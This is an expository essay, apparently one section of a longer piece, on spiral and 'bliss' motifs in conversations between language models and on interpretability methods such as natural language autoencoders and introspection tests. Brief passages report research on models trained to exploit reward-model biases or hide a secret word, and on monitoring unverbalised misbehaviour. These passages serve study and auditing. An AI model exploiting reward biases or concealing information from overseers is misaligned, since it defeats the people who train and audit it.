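The cyclone emoji appeared in 33 of 200 conversations (16.5%) and averaged 15.0 uses. That average must cover all 200 conversations, because 33 conversations averaging 15 uses would total only 495, and the most extreme conversation alone had 2,725. The total is therefore about 3,000. Without the extreme conversation, about 275 uses remain, an average of eight or nine for each of the other 32 conversations that used the emoji, or 1.4 across all 199 remaining conversations. The cyclone ranks third of the twelve emoji by average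 use, but it would rank tenth without each emoji's heaviest conversation.

The 2,725 cyclone emojis probably came from a repetition loop. After several hundred copies of one symbol, another copy is a very likely next token. The other 32 conversations are better evidence that the spiral was a recurring motif, though a minor one. In a transcript that Anthropic published, the models surrounded the emoji with lines such as "All gratitude in one spiral", so Opus 4 connected the symbol with the word.

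The models reached the bliss state partly because they had to keep talking. When allowed to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually hadn't reached the spiritual stage. The state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, where about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns.

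### Whether newer models still do it

Anthropic later ran a similar experiment on several generations of Claude, again with 200 conversations per model, and published the results in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. When instances of the same model talked to each other, the bliss ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6's conversations most often ended in an exchange of single emoji (57%), while 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the instances could not stop. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2 and Mythos Preview averaged 37. The card lists the distinctive emoji of each group of models, and none of the lists includes the cyclone, but the card does not count that symbol separately.

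Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found that the bliss state still occurs in some models. They ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign each finished conversation to one of six phases. They counted the last two phases, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases within the first half of the conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

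Anthropic saw no bliss endings in Sonnet 4.5's generation, so the two results seem to conflict. Different definitions may explain this. Anthropic describes the bliss ending as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. The Sonnet 4.5 ending that Lopez-Sola and colleagues print has none of these, only short lines about gratitude and silence. Their prompt also encouraged introspection more strongly, inviting the models to explore any direction that "calls to you".

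Some models in use in 2026 still drift into spiritual language, but it is unclear whether they still write about spirals. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not count mentions of spirals, and the conversation endings they print contain none. One of the DeepSeek endings refers to a circle that "has found its final shape". The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists no section on such conversations.

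### Spiral personas among ChatGPT users

The best-known examples of ChatGPT writing about spirals come from posts by its users. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong post, Adele Lopez (2025) describes searching by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. She found many users who believed they had "awakened" a personality in their chatbot and who then posted its manifestos and poems. She called these personalities "spiral personas" because spirals were a major theme in their writing. In these texts, "the Spiral" meant the unity of AIs, self-awareness, growth through repetition, and sometimes the technological singularity. "Recursion" meant much the same thing.

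Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all of them began with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. She suspects OpenAI's 27 March update, because the rise came before two changes that others had blamed. The trend weakened in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days.

This evidence shows that the motif existed, but not how common it was. Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, and no one has counted the ChatGPT conversations in which spirals never came up. She also found few full transcripts, so it is often impossible to tell whether the user or the model mentioned spirals first. Some personas opposed the Spiral, apparently because their users did.

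The cases are not independent either. Users shared "seed" prompts designed to bring out such a persona, and when Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT-5, about half worked. She argues that the main themes mostly arose separately, citing users who were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own insights. But most of those users were talking to GPT-4o, so a single tendency in that model could have produced the same ideas in all their conversations. Lopez is unsure how far the personas share a coherent set of ideas.

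A commenter on the post objected that it pays too little attention to what the users believed. Someone who thinks a text comes from a newly conscious being has a reason to post it, even if it is dull. Users were therefore much more likely to post a text about awakening to Reddit than an ordinary answer about tax.

### Small biases that build up

Scott Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, compares the conversations between Claudes to repeated copying. If someone asks ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph, then to reproduce each new copy, every version differs slightly from the one before. When the differences lean in one direction, hundreds of copies end in a grotesque caricature. Alexander suggests that training Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious made it "kind of a hippie", with a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and bliss. This tendency is too weak to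 notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it can build up when each reply responds to another Claude. For example, if every reply contained 5% more spiritual language than the last, there would be almost 19 times as much after 60 replies.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about their experiments at Anthropic, Bowman and Fish say the causes are still uncertain. Bowman thinks Alexander's account is about right, and says that if a model's warm, open-hearted tendency builds on itself 50 times, "you get mantras and spiral emojis". Fish is more surprised that the conversations so often reach this particular extreme than that they reach one at all. Their interviewer points out that if each reply exaggerated the last, the conversations should become more and more excited, but the longest ones calm down until the models send almost nothing.

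Models may write about spirals partly because they have run out of things to say. Bowman describes conversations that reach a natural stopping point, turn to gratitude and only then become blissful. This would also explain why models that could end the conversation rarely reached the spiritual stage. The later Claude models also seem to run out of things to say, but they fill the remaining turns with single emoji or with talk about being unable to finish.

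Models can also get stuck repeating content that isn't spiritual. In one example from Lopez-Sola and colleagues, two instances of Grok 4.3 became stuck on an imagined lawsuit about a flood and opened message after message with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". The content of the repetition therefore seems to depend on the model.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested this idea under more controlled conditions. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes with two copies of the same model and sometimes with two different ones. They converted each reply into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences reflected the model more than the subject. To measure whether a model A had its own typical ending, they compared it with the model B whose endings were closest:

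S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own mean, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final replies and B's. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign that A's endings are separate, and all eight models in their table passed. But the numerator can be rewritten:

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between the two means)²

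The score therefore cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical endings would score 2. Only four of the eight scored above 2, so this measure is weak evidence of separate endings.

Ko and Geiping's other results are more convincing. When they repeated some conversations with different random seeds, the models ended in similar regions. The models still moved apart when they removed the instruction to argue for or against the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model did, and its partners began to do the same. GPT-4.1 nano, by contrast, moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual ending.

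The study supports the view that long conversations bring out a model's own habits, but not the view that every slight tendency grows. When neither side had an assigned position, the models' stated opinions settled at different levels without becoming steadily more extreme. A fixed topic may keep a conversation from drifting as it would if the models could discuss anything, so this result limits Alexander's explanation without refuting it. Ko and Geiping also did not count spirals, so the debates provide no direct evidence about them.

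### Training data, rewards and prompts

Repeated amplification needs an initial tendency, and training data is one possible source. Spiritual writing often uses images of cycles and unity, and people have written about talking machines for decades. The Reddit posts are unlikely to be the main source for Opus 4, because its public web data ran only to March 2025 and Lopez dates the surge to April. They could have influenced later models, and Lopez says many of the manifestos were written for this purpose. But the bliss ending Anthropic reported disappeared in later Claude models, so if the posts had an effect, it was too weak to preserve that ending.

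Training data also doesn't easily explain why models differ so much, since their developers draw on much of the same web. Later training may matter more. In a comparable case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them.

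The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably partly because OpenAI used some model-written answers as training examples. OpenAI could find the cause because it had access to the rewards and training data. Nobody has published a similar investigation of spirals, so a reward for warmth or poetic language is a plausible cause, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Prompts also contribute. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the model that it was an AI talking to another AI, and gave it no subject to discuss. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted single models to keep attending to their own processing. Descriptions of the resulting state were more similar across model families than descriptions of any comparison state. Self-referential prompts can therefore lead different models to use similar language even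 without a second model to amplify it.

The opening message can matter too. All five of DeepSeek V4 Flash's conversations that began with "Hello!" reached the bliss state, but none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem did, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. That is a small sample, and other evidence suggests that prompts do not fully determine the outcome. Bowman tried to steer Claude towards the dark prophecies he had seen in conversations online, but got almost none and kept finding bliss instead.

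### Why a spiral and not another symbol

These explanations account for spiritual language better than for the choice of a spiral. A model may also choose the spiral because it fits the conversation. Two models that keep returning to the same theme with more feeling each time are moving in a spiral in the looser sense. If so, the model would be using the pattern that connects the drawing, the staircase and the wage story.

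A model could also write "spiral" because the word often appears near "consciousness" and "infinity" in its training data. To tell these explanations apart, one could check whether models write about spirals when something returns changed and about circles when it returns unchanged. In the published examples, models don't make this distinction. Opus 4 set "one spiral" beside "one turn" and followed the cyclones with infinity symbols, while the ChatGPT personas used "the Spiral" for so many important things that the word carries little information about shape.

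Counting how often a model writes the word or symbol does not show whether it can recognise a spiral. The 33 conversations with cyclone emoji show that Opus 4 often produces the symbol, and the 2,725 copies in one of them show how long a loop can run. Neither number shows whether the model would recognise a spiral in a list of coordinates, just as frequent mentions of goblins do not show that a model is good at identifying them in drawings. Opus 4.5 used almost no emoji in these conversations, but it may recognise spirals as well as Opus 4 does. Finding out would take a test in which the pattern appears without the word.

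## Translating internal states into words

A model might track a spiral in a list of coordinates without writing the word "spiral". The logit lens can match such a state only to single tokens, and an SAE feature means little until someone labels it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. If the word "spiral" appeared in those paragraphs, it would not prove that the model had recognised the pattern, because another language model writes them and is trained to produce text from which the activation can be rebuilt, whether or not the text is accurate.

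### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from three copies of the same language model. The first, the target model, is the one they want to understand, and it never changes. The second, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation from one layer of the target, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a token's vector, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The third, the activation reconstructor, predicts the original activation from this description alone.

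Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to minimise the average rebuilding error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's activation for that text. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict h from z. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when AR(z) is closer to h. An added penalty helps keep its text readable.

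At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the matching activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The style of the lists survived the later training. The instructions given to Opus suggested noting when patterns "repeat, mirror, or continue", so when an NLA's text mentions a repeating pattern, that may partly be a result of those instructions.

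The researchers measure quality by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect copy gives 1. The NLAs scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after the initial lists and between 0.6 and 0.8 at the end of training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports 0.70 for a Qwen model trained on 20,000 documents, a fifth of the original number.

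Even the best of these scores leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and that fifth could include information about a spiral. If the difference between a spiral and a circle accounted for 1% of the variance, the verbalizer could omit it and lower the FVE by at most 0.01. The absence of the word "spiral" would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not represented one. An NLA trained at one layer can also miss a concept that an NLA trained at another layer finds.

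### Why an accurate rebuild can come from a wrong description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer writes "spiral" for any nest of curved lines, and the reconstructor learns to turn "spiral" into the typical activation for such nests. The reconstruction error would be low, even though the word would be wrong for every set of concentric rings.

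Identifying an activation can also take little information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method that Chalnev developed independently. Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Choosing one item from 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, which a few correct themes could supply even if many other details were false.

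Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. These tests would not expose the misuse of "spiral" for rings, because a paraphrase such as "coil" would probably lead the reconstructor to a similar activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a comparison with an independent reconstructor that did not train alongside the verbalizer. If an explanation works well only with the original reconstructor, that reconstructor and the verbalizer have probably come to use some words in their own way. The paper also judges each claim in an explanation separately, so that a false claim is not overlooked among several true ones.

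Part of the problem lies in the objective, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out. For example, if activations had only two numbers, one text might fit (1,0) and (−1,0) equally often, and another might fit (0,1) and (0,−1) equally often. For both texts, the reconstructor's best single guess is (0,0), with a squared error of 1. If the activation is (1,0), the verbalizer receives the same reward for either text, although only the first one fits. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations compatible with a text. The second text would then receive a lower reward, because (1,0) is very unlikely given that text.

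### Invented details

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about a man who saw a carrot. The natural language autoencoder's text mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use, but it also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading such texts for their themes and checking any findings with other methods.

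To test which parts of NLA texts are reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the texts' claims about the input and compare them with the input. General themes were right more often than specific details, and even false details tended to be related to the subject. For example, the NLA text for a passage on Korean history included a historical source that was not in the passage. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true, although neighbouring activations share most of their context, so they could also lead to the same mistake.

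The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in rebuilding error. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims. False claims related to the subject contributed more to the rebuild than unrelated ones. This suggests why a verbalizer might invent details, since naming the wrong Korean source still indicates that the passage is about Korean history. Similarly, the verbalizer might write "spiral" for the woman in the tower because the activation contains "staircase", even if the activation doesn't represent her return to the same direction at a greater height.

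Studies disagree on whether explanations of a model's activations contain more unfounded claims as training continues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* found that unsupported details increased with training, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Across Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA explanations still became more useful, but unsupported details increased less.

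All these checks compare the text with the input, so they can't show whether the activation itself represents a spiral. If the NLA described a list of coordinates as winding outward, a researcher could easily confirm this from the list. But the activation might encode only that the numbers grow in size and change sign, and the verbalizer could infer the spiral from that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer might make such inferences, but they expect fewer of them than when someone asks the target model a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives one activation rather than the whole conversation.

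### When the translator already knows the answer

Anthropic's auditing test shows how hard it is to separate a model's state from the translator's knowledge. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The training included invented documents about an Oxford study of these biases. An automated auditor had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without an NLA. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not their common cause.

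The NLA found a general idea behind several different behaviours, which is encouraging for anyone looking for an abstract pattern. However, the researchers made the verbalizer from a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford study, and it could have added the idea after recognising one of the habits. An NLA at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. This is evidence against that being the full explanation, because it shows that the idea's appearance depended on which activations the verbalizer received. The same problem applies to spirals, since a verbalizer copied from any large model will already contain a good deal of information about them.

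In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs on vectors whose meaning they already knew. Some came from analogies, in which they subtracted one word's activation and added another's, as in "king − man + woman". The NLA's text mostly named the target ("queen" in this example) and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. They also gave the NLA the difference in activations between an ordinary model and a version trained to conceal a secret word, and its text revealed the word in most cases. The text evidently depends on the vector, at least when the concept is a single word.

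*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores how strongly an activation supports each concept on a fixed list, instead of generating open-ended text. As a control, the experimenter keeps the list but swaps in the activation from a different input. If "spiral" still ranked first, the ranking would reflect a bias in the method rather than the model's state.

### Editing the translation

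Researchers can also use an NLA to change the target model's behaviour. In the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house" in the NLA's text. They rebuilt an activation from each version and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then steered Opus 4.6 by adding a multiple of Δ at the end of the couplet's first line. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

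The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have promoted that word. To avoid this problem, a second experiment used a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit named no particular number, so it probably affected how the model represented the reward. However, the setting was fragile, and the behaviour did not appear to be reproducible through Anthropic's public interface.

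An equivalent edit for a spiral would replace "winding outward" with "going round at the same distance". If the model then continued the list of points with a circle, the phrase would correspond to something the model uses. But an NLA describes what one activation contains, not how activations are arranged, so it could not have shown that Gemma arranges water words and temperatures in similar ways.

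### Scoring labels for SAE features

Automatic labels for SAE features raise the same difficulty, because a language model usually writes them too. Because an SAE can have millions of features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source system for writing and scoring labels, and introduces five new scoring techniques.

A common way to score a label is to test whether it predicts when the feature will be active. A judge, often another language model, reads the label and some new passages and guesses which of them activate the feature. The score depends on whether those passages include near misses, meaning passages about things similar to what the label names. If a feature labelled "spirals" actually responds to any nest of curved lines, the judge will do well on passages about tax law but badly on passages about concentric rings. The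 test also covers only what activates a feature, which Arad and colleagues found can differ from what the feature makes a model write.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, tried using NLAs for both jobs. They gave the verbalizer an SAE feature's vector in place of an ordinary activation, and it sometimes wrote a label that matched the passages that activated the feature. They also tried three ways of scoring existing labels:

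- They turned the label into an activation with the reconstructor and compared the result with the feature's vector. The scores were almost always very bad.
- They compared the meaning of the label with the meaning of the verbalizer's text, which worked moderately well.
- They made the same comparison using only the text's last paragraph, which tended to describe the current token. This worked slightly better.

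Lin and Chanin stress that they don't know why any of this works and that their tests were unscientific. Agreement between a label and an NLA's text is also weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because two language models may both tend to call any nested curves a spiral.

### Asking the model what it notices

The most direct alternative is to ask the model about its internal state. A plausible answer proves little, since a model can produce one without access to that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first released by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) therefore created states whose content he knew. He added a concept's vector to a model's activations, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed anything.

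Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, according to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the experiments. In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to think, or not to think, about a word while writing a sentence. Internal activity for that word was stronger when they were told to think about it. Lindsey also found that models could sometimes recall an earlier internal state and distinguish it from text they had read.

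False alarms matter as much as successes, because a model that always reported an injected thought would never miss one. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in its trained assistant role, so they think the ability comes largely from post-training. Even without false alarms, a "no" answer is weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of all trials contained an injected vector and the model detected a fifth of those vectors, 44% of its "no" answers would be wrong.

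Detecting a change and naming it turned out to be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment in large open-source models. The models often detected an injection but could not reliably identify the concept, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. If researchers injected a vector for spirals and the model answered "spiral", they would need to check how often it gave the same answer for other vectors.

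Training can improve the naming. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) taught a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to report injected concepts, and the model correctly named some that had not appeared in its training, such as "volcano". The model is rather like an NLA's verbalizer, since both have learned to turn an unfamiliar vector into words. This result does not show that the model could name a state it had formed itself while reading coordinates.

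A commenter on a LessWrong post about Lindsey's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* raises the related objection that the research treats detecting an external signal as introspection. The commenter also notes that people are unaware of many of their own mental processes, including individual eye movements. An injected vector may stand out because it does not fit the rest of the activation, whereas the representation of a spiral inferred from a list of points would fit. A model could therefore pass the injection test for "spiral" without having access to its ordinary representation of one.

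### Anthropic's December 2026 update

Anthropic's interpretability team now works mainly on present-day safety problems, such as misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and towards research that could help within about 18 months, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so its output reveals less about how it reached an answer.

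Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. The team also investigates what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, and NLAs have helped to explain some odd behaviour. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's text mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they later found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. A researcher who finds "spiral" in an NLA's text would need similar supporting evidence before treating the word as a finding about the model.

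## How to test for a spiral concept inside a model

Researchers have found features labelled "spiral" in vision networks and language models. The labels mostly describe which inputs activate a feature or which words it promotes, so they don't show whether the same feature would be active for a list of points or a story about wages that follows a spiral pattern without naming it. Testing this would require presenting the pattern in several forms without its name, alongside patterns that are almost spirals. The experiment described here is a proposal, and all the results given for it are predictions or invented numbers.

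### Documented spiral features

In *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) sorted the first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, into families. They list spirals among the shapes that one layer detects by combining simpler curves. They call the families ad hoc and say they studied many neurons for only a few minutes, so it is uncertain whether the spiral detectors also respond to concentric circles.

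*Network Dissection* (2017) automated this kind of labelling by comparing a neuron's responses with concepts that people had marked in pictures. It calculated a score by dividing the area where the neuron's response and the label overlap by their combined area. In results from MIT CSAIL for one network, a single neuron received the label "spiralled", with a score of 0.04. Three "swirly" neurons scored between 0.04 and 0.07, and one for "cracked" surfaces scored 0.14.

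One feature of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia has the label "mentions of spirals or metaphorical downward spirals". The table shows seven other features from the same site. Language models wrote the labels. The last column gives the share of tokens on which each feature is active.

| Model and layer | Label | Some of the tokens it promotes | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | "references to spirals" | spiral, staircase, vortex | 0.018% |
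| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | "words related to spiraling or escalation" | spiral, downward, snowball, staircase | 0.097% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "terms related to spirals and spiral patterns" | als, alling, chute | 0.014% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 12 | "terms related to twisting, winding, and spiral shapes or actions" | winding, espiral, twist | 0.369% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 31, small dictionary | "coiled, twisted, and wrapped things" | twisting, spiral, coiled | 0.330% |
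| Gemma 3 27B, layer 31, large dictionary | "representing spirals, growth, or cycles" | LE, Eve, Spinach | 0.007% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | "terms related to spirals and spiral arrangements in various contexts" | autoIncrement, EconPapers, Spiral | 1.196% |

The layer 9 feature in GPT-2 promotes words for a shape ("staircase") and for things getting worse ("downward", "snowball"). The model may link drawn spirals with figurative ones, or it may only have learned that "spiral staircase" and "downward spiral" are common phrases. The Llama feature seems even more closely tied to the written word, since it promotes "als" and "alling", which complete "spirals" and "spiralling". The Gemma 2 9B feature also promotes the Spanish "espiral", so it does not depend on English spelling, but it covers winding and twisting in general.

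Two of the labels are doubtful. The Gemma 2 2B feature is active on about one token in 84, but ordinary text mentions spirals far less often than that. The feature from the large Gemma 3 dictionary promotes "Eve" and "Spinach", which have no obvious connection to spirals. However, a feature can detect a concept without promoting words for it.

Another Gemma 3 27B feature on Neuronpedia comes closer to representing spirals across different kinds of text. It is active on code that draws arcs, on a formula for circumference and on prose about a helical arrangement. But much of that code draws complete circles, so the feature probably represents round shapes in general. The site also has a feature that makes the model more likely to output "helix" and another for feedback loops. The feedback-loop feature might be active on a wage-price story whether or not the model connects the story with spirals.

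### Texts with and without the pattern

The experiment uses the looser definition of a spiral, which includes the path of the woman in the tower even though it is a helix. The table gives examples of each pattern.

| Form | Spiral | Circle | Concentric circles | Growth without turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII art, SVG paths | One line winding outward | One closed ring | Separate rings around one centre | A straight line outward |
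| Coordinates | (1,0), (0,2), (−3,0), (0,−4) | (2,0), (0,2), (−2,0), (0,−2) | Two closed circuits, at distances 1 and 2 | (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (4,0) |
| Prose | A woman climbs a tower and faces north again one floor higher | A guard walks round one floor | Several guards each walk round their own floor | A lift rises without turning |
| Wages and prices | Pay rises push up prices, which lead to more pay rises | Pay and prices push each other up, then back down to where they began | Several towns repeat such a cycle, each around its own price level | Pay and prices rise for unrelated reasons |

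None of these texts contains "spiral", "coil" or "winding". Another group contains the word "spiral" but not the pattern, such as a story about a child who misspells it in a test. The experimenter should also remove comments and descriptive names from the SVG code, as Tarng and colleagues did for the faces in their Transformer Circuits Thread study.

The spiral and non-spiral examples should match in length and vocabulary, so that a model can't tell them apart by those features. For coordinates, a useful control is the same points in random order, which keeps every number but destroys the spiral. Some lists should also have an unusual centre, such as (40, −7).

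The experiment would use 50 texts for each pattern in each of the five forms, or 1,000 texts in total, plus the controls. The experimenter records the activation at the end of each text, when the model has read the whole pattern. Gemma 3 27B would be a suitable model because its public SAEs make part of the analysis easy. The model should also try to continue each pattern. If it can't continue an ASCII spiral, it may lack a spiral state for ASCII art only because it can't read the drawing.

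### Four hypotheses and what each predicts

- Word only: the model has a state for the word "spiral" but none for the pattern.
- Drawn shape only: one state covers ASCII art, SVG and perhaps coordinates, but not towers or wages.
- Shared direction: one direction in activation space is active for the pattern in every form.
- Matched arrangements: each form has its own region, and the regions have the same layout without sharing a direction, as Cowley and colleagues found for water words and temperatures.

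| Test | Word only | Drawn shape only | Shared direction | Matched arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on one form and tested on another | Fails without the word | Works between drawings | Works between all forms | Works within a form, fails between forms |
| SAE features | Active on the spelling test, inactive on unlabelled spirals | Active on drawings | One feature active on every form | Different features for each form |
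| RSA | No grouping by pattern | Spirals group together across drawings | Spirals group together across all forms | No grouping across forms, but similar layouts within them |
| Steering | Adds the word but doesn't change a list or drawing | Changes drawings, not stories | A vector from one form changes the others | A vector works only in its own form |
| Naming | Correct only when the text contains the word | Correct for drawings | Correct for all forms | May be correct for all forms |

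A model's ability to name spirals doesn't show whether its representations of different forms share a direction or only have matching arrangements, because the model could learn to produce the word separately for each form. The results could also be mixed, with drawings and coordinates sharing a direction while wages have only a matching arrangement.

To test for matched arrangements, the experimenter needs graded examples in each form. For instance, the spirals could have one, two or three turns and grow slowly, moderately or fast, which gives nine variants. Each form then has 36 distances between pairs of variants, and the experimenter can check whether the distances for coordinates follow the same order as those for wages. Shuffled pairings of the variants and straight lines of different lengths would serve as controls.

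### A small RSA worked by hand

Suppose a spiral and a circle each appear as ASCII art, as coordinates and as prose. The six texts form 15 pairs, of which six share a pattern (three pairs of spirals and three of circles), three share a form, and six share neither. The table gives invented similarities for three models and the resulting scores. Each score is a rank correlation, the measure that Opiełka and colleagues applied to attention heads. The pattern score correlates the similarities with a list that has a 1 for each pair with the same pattern and a 0 for every other pair. The form score does the same for form.

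| Model | Same pattern (6 pairs) | Same form (3 pairs) | Neither (6 pairs) | Pattern score | Form score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by pattern | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.41 |
| Sorts by form | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.41 | 1 |
| Sorts by form, with a trace of pattern | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The negative scores arise because no pair shares both pattern and form. When the similarities have only two values, the rank correlation reduces to a calculation with counts:

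(0 × 6 − 6 × 3) / √(6 × 9 × 3 × 12) = −0.41

In the numerator, no pairs share both properties, six share neither, six share only the pattern and three share only the form. Under the square root, 6 pairs share a pattern and 9 don't, while 3 pairs share a form and 12 don't.

The model with a trace of pattern has a pattern score of only 0.30 because the three same-form pairs rank above all the others. If the experimenter leaves those pairs out, every same-pattern pair (0.3) ranks above every other pair (0.2), and the score rises to 1. This shows that the model has a small but completely consistent code for the pattern. In a model that sorts only by form, the 12 remaining pairs are all tied.

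Six texts are too few for a real test. They come in three forms, each with one spiral and one circle, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to assign the labels. Swapping every label gives the same grouping, so only four groupings are different, and a model that grouped the texts arbitrarily would match the right one a quarter of the time. A model that tracked growth alone would also score 1, since the spirals grow and the circles don't. The full experiment needs many texts and the examples of growth without turning.

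### Controls for the probes

A flexible probe trained and tested on a single form of text, such as coordinates, might learn arbitrary labels and so reveal little about the model. A probe trained on coordinates and tested on stories about towers can't succeed by memorising its training texts, but it could still rely on something else that the two sets of spirals have in common, such as length.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They train the same kind of probe on random labels and compute its selectivity:

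selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

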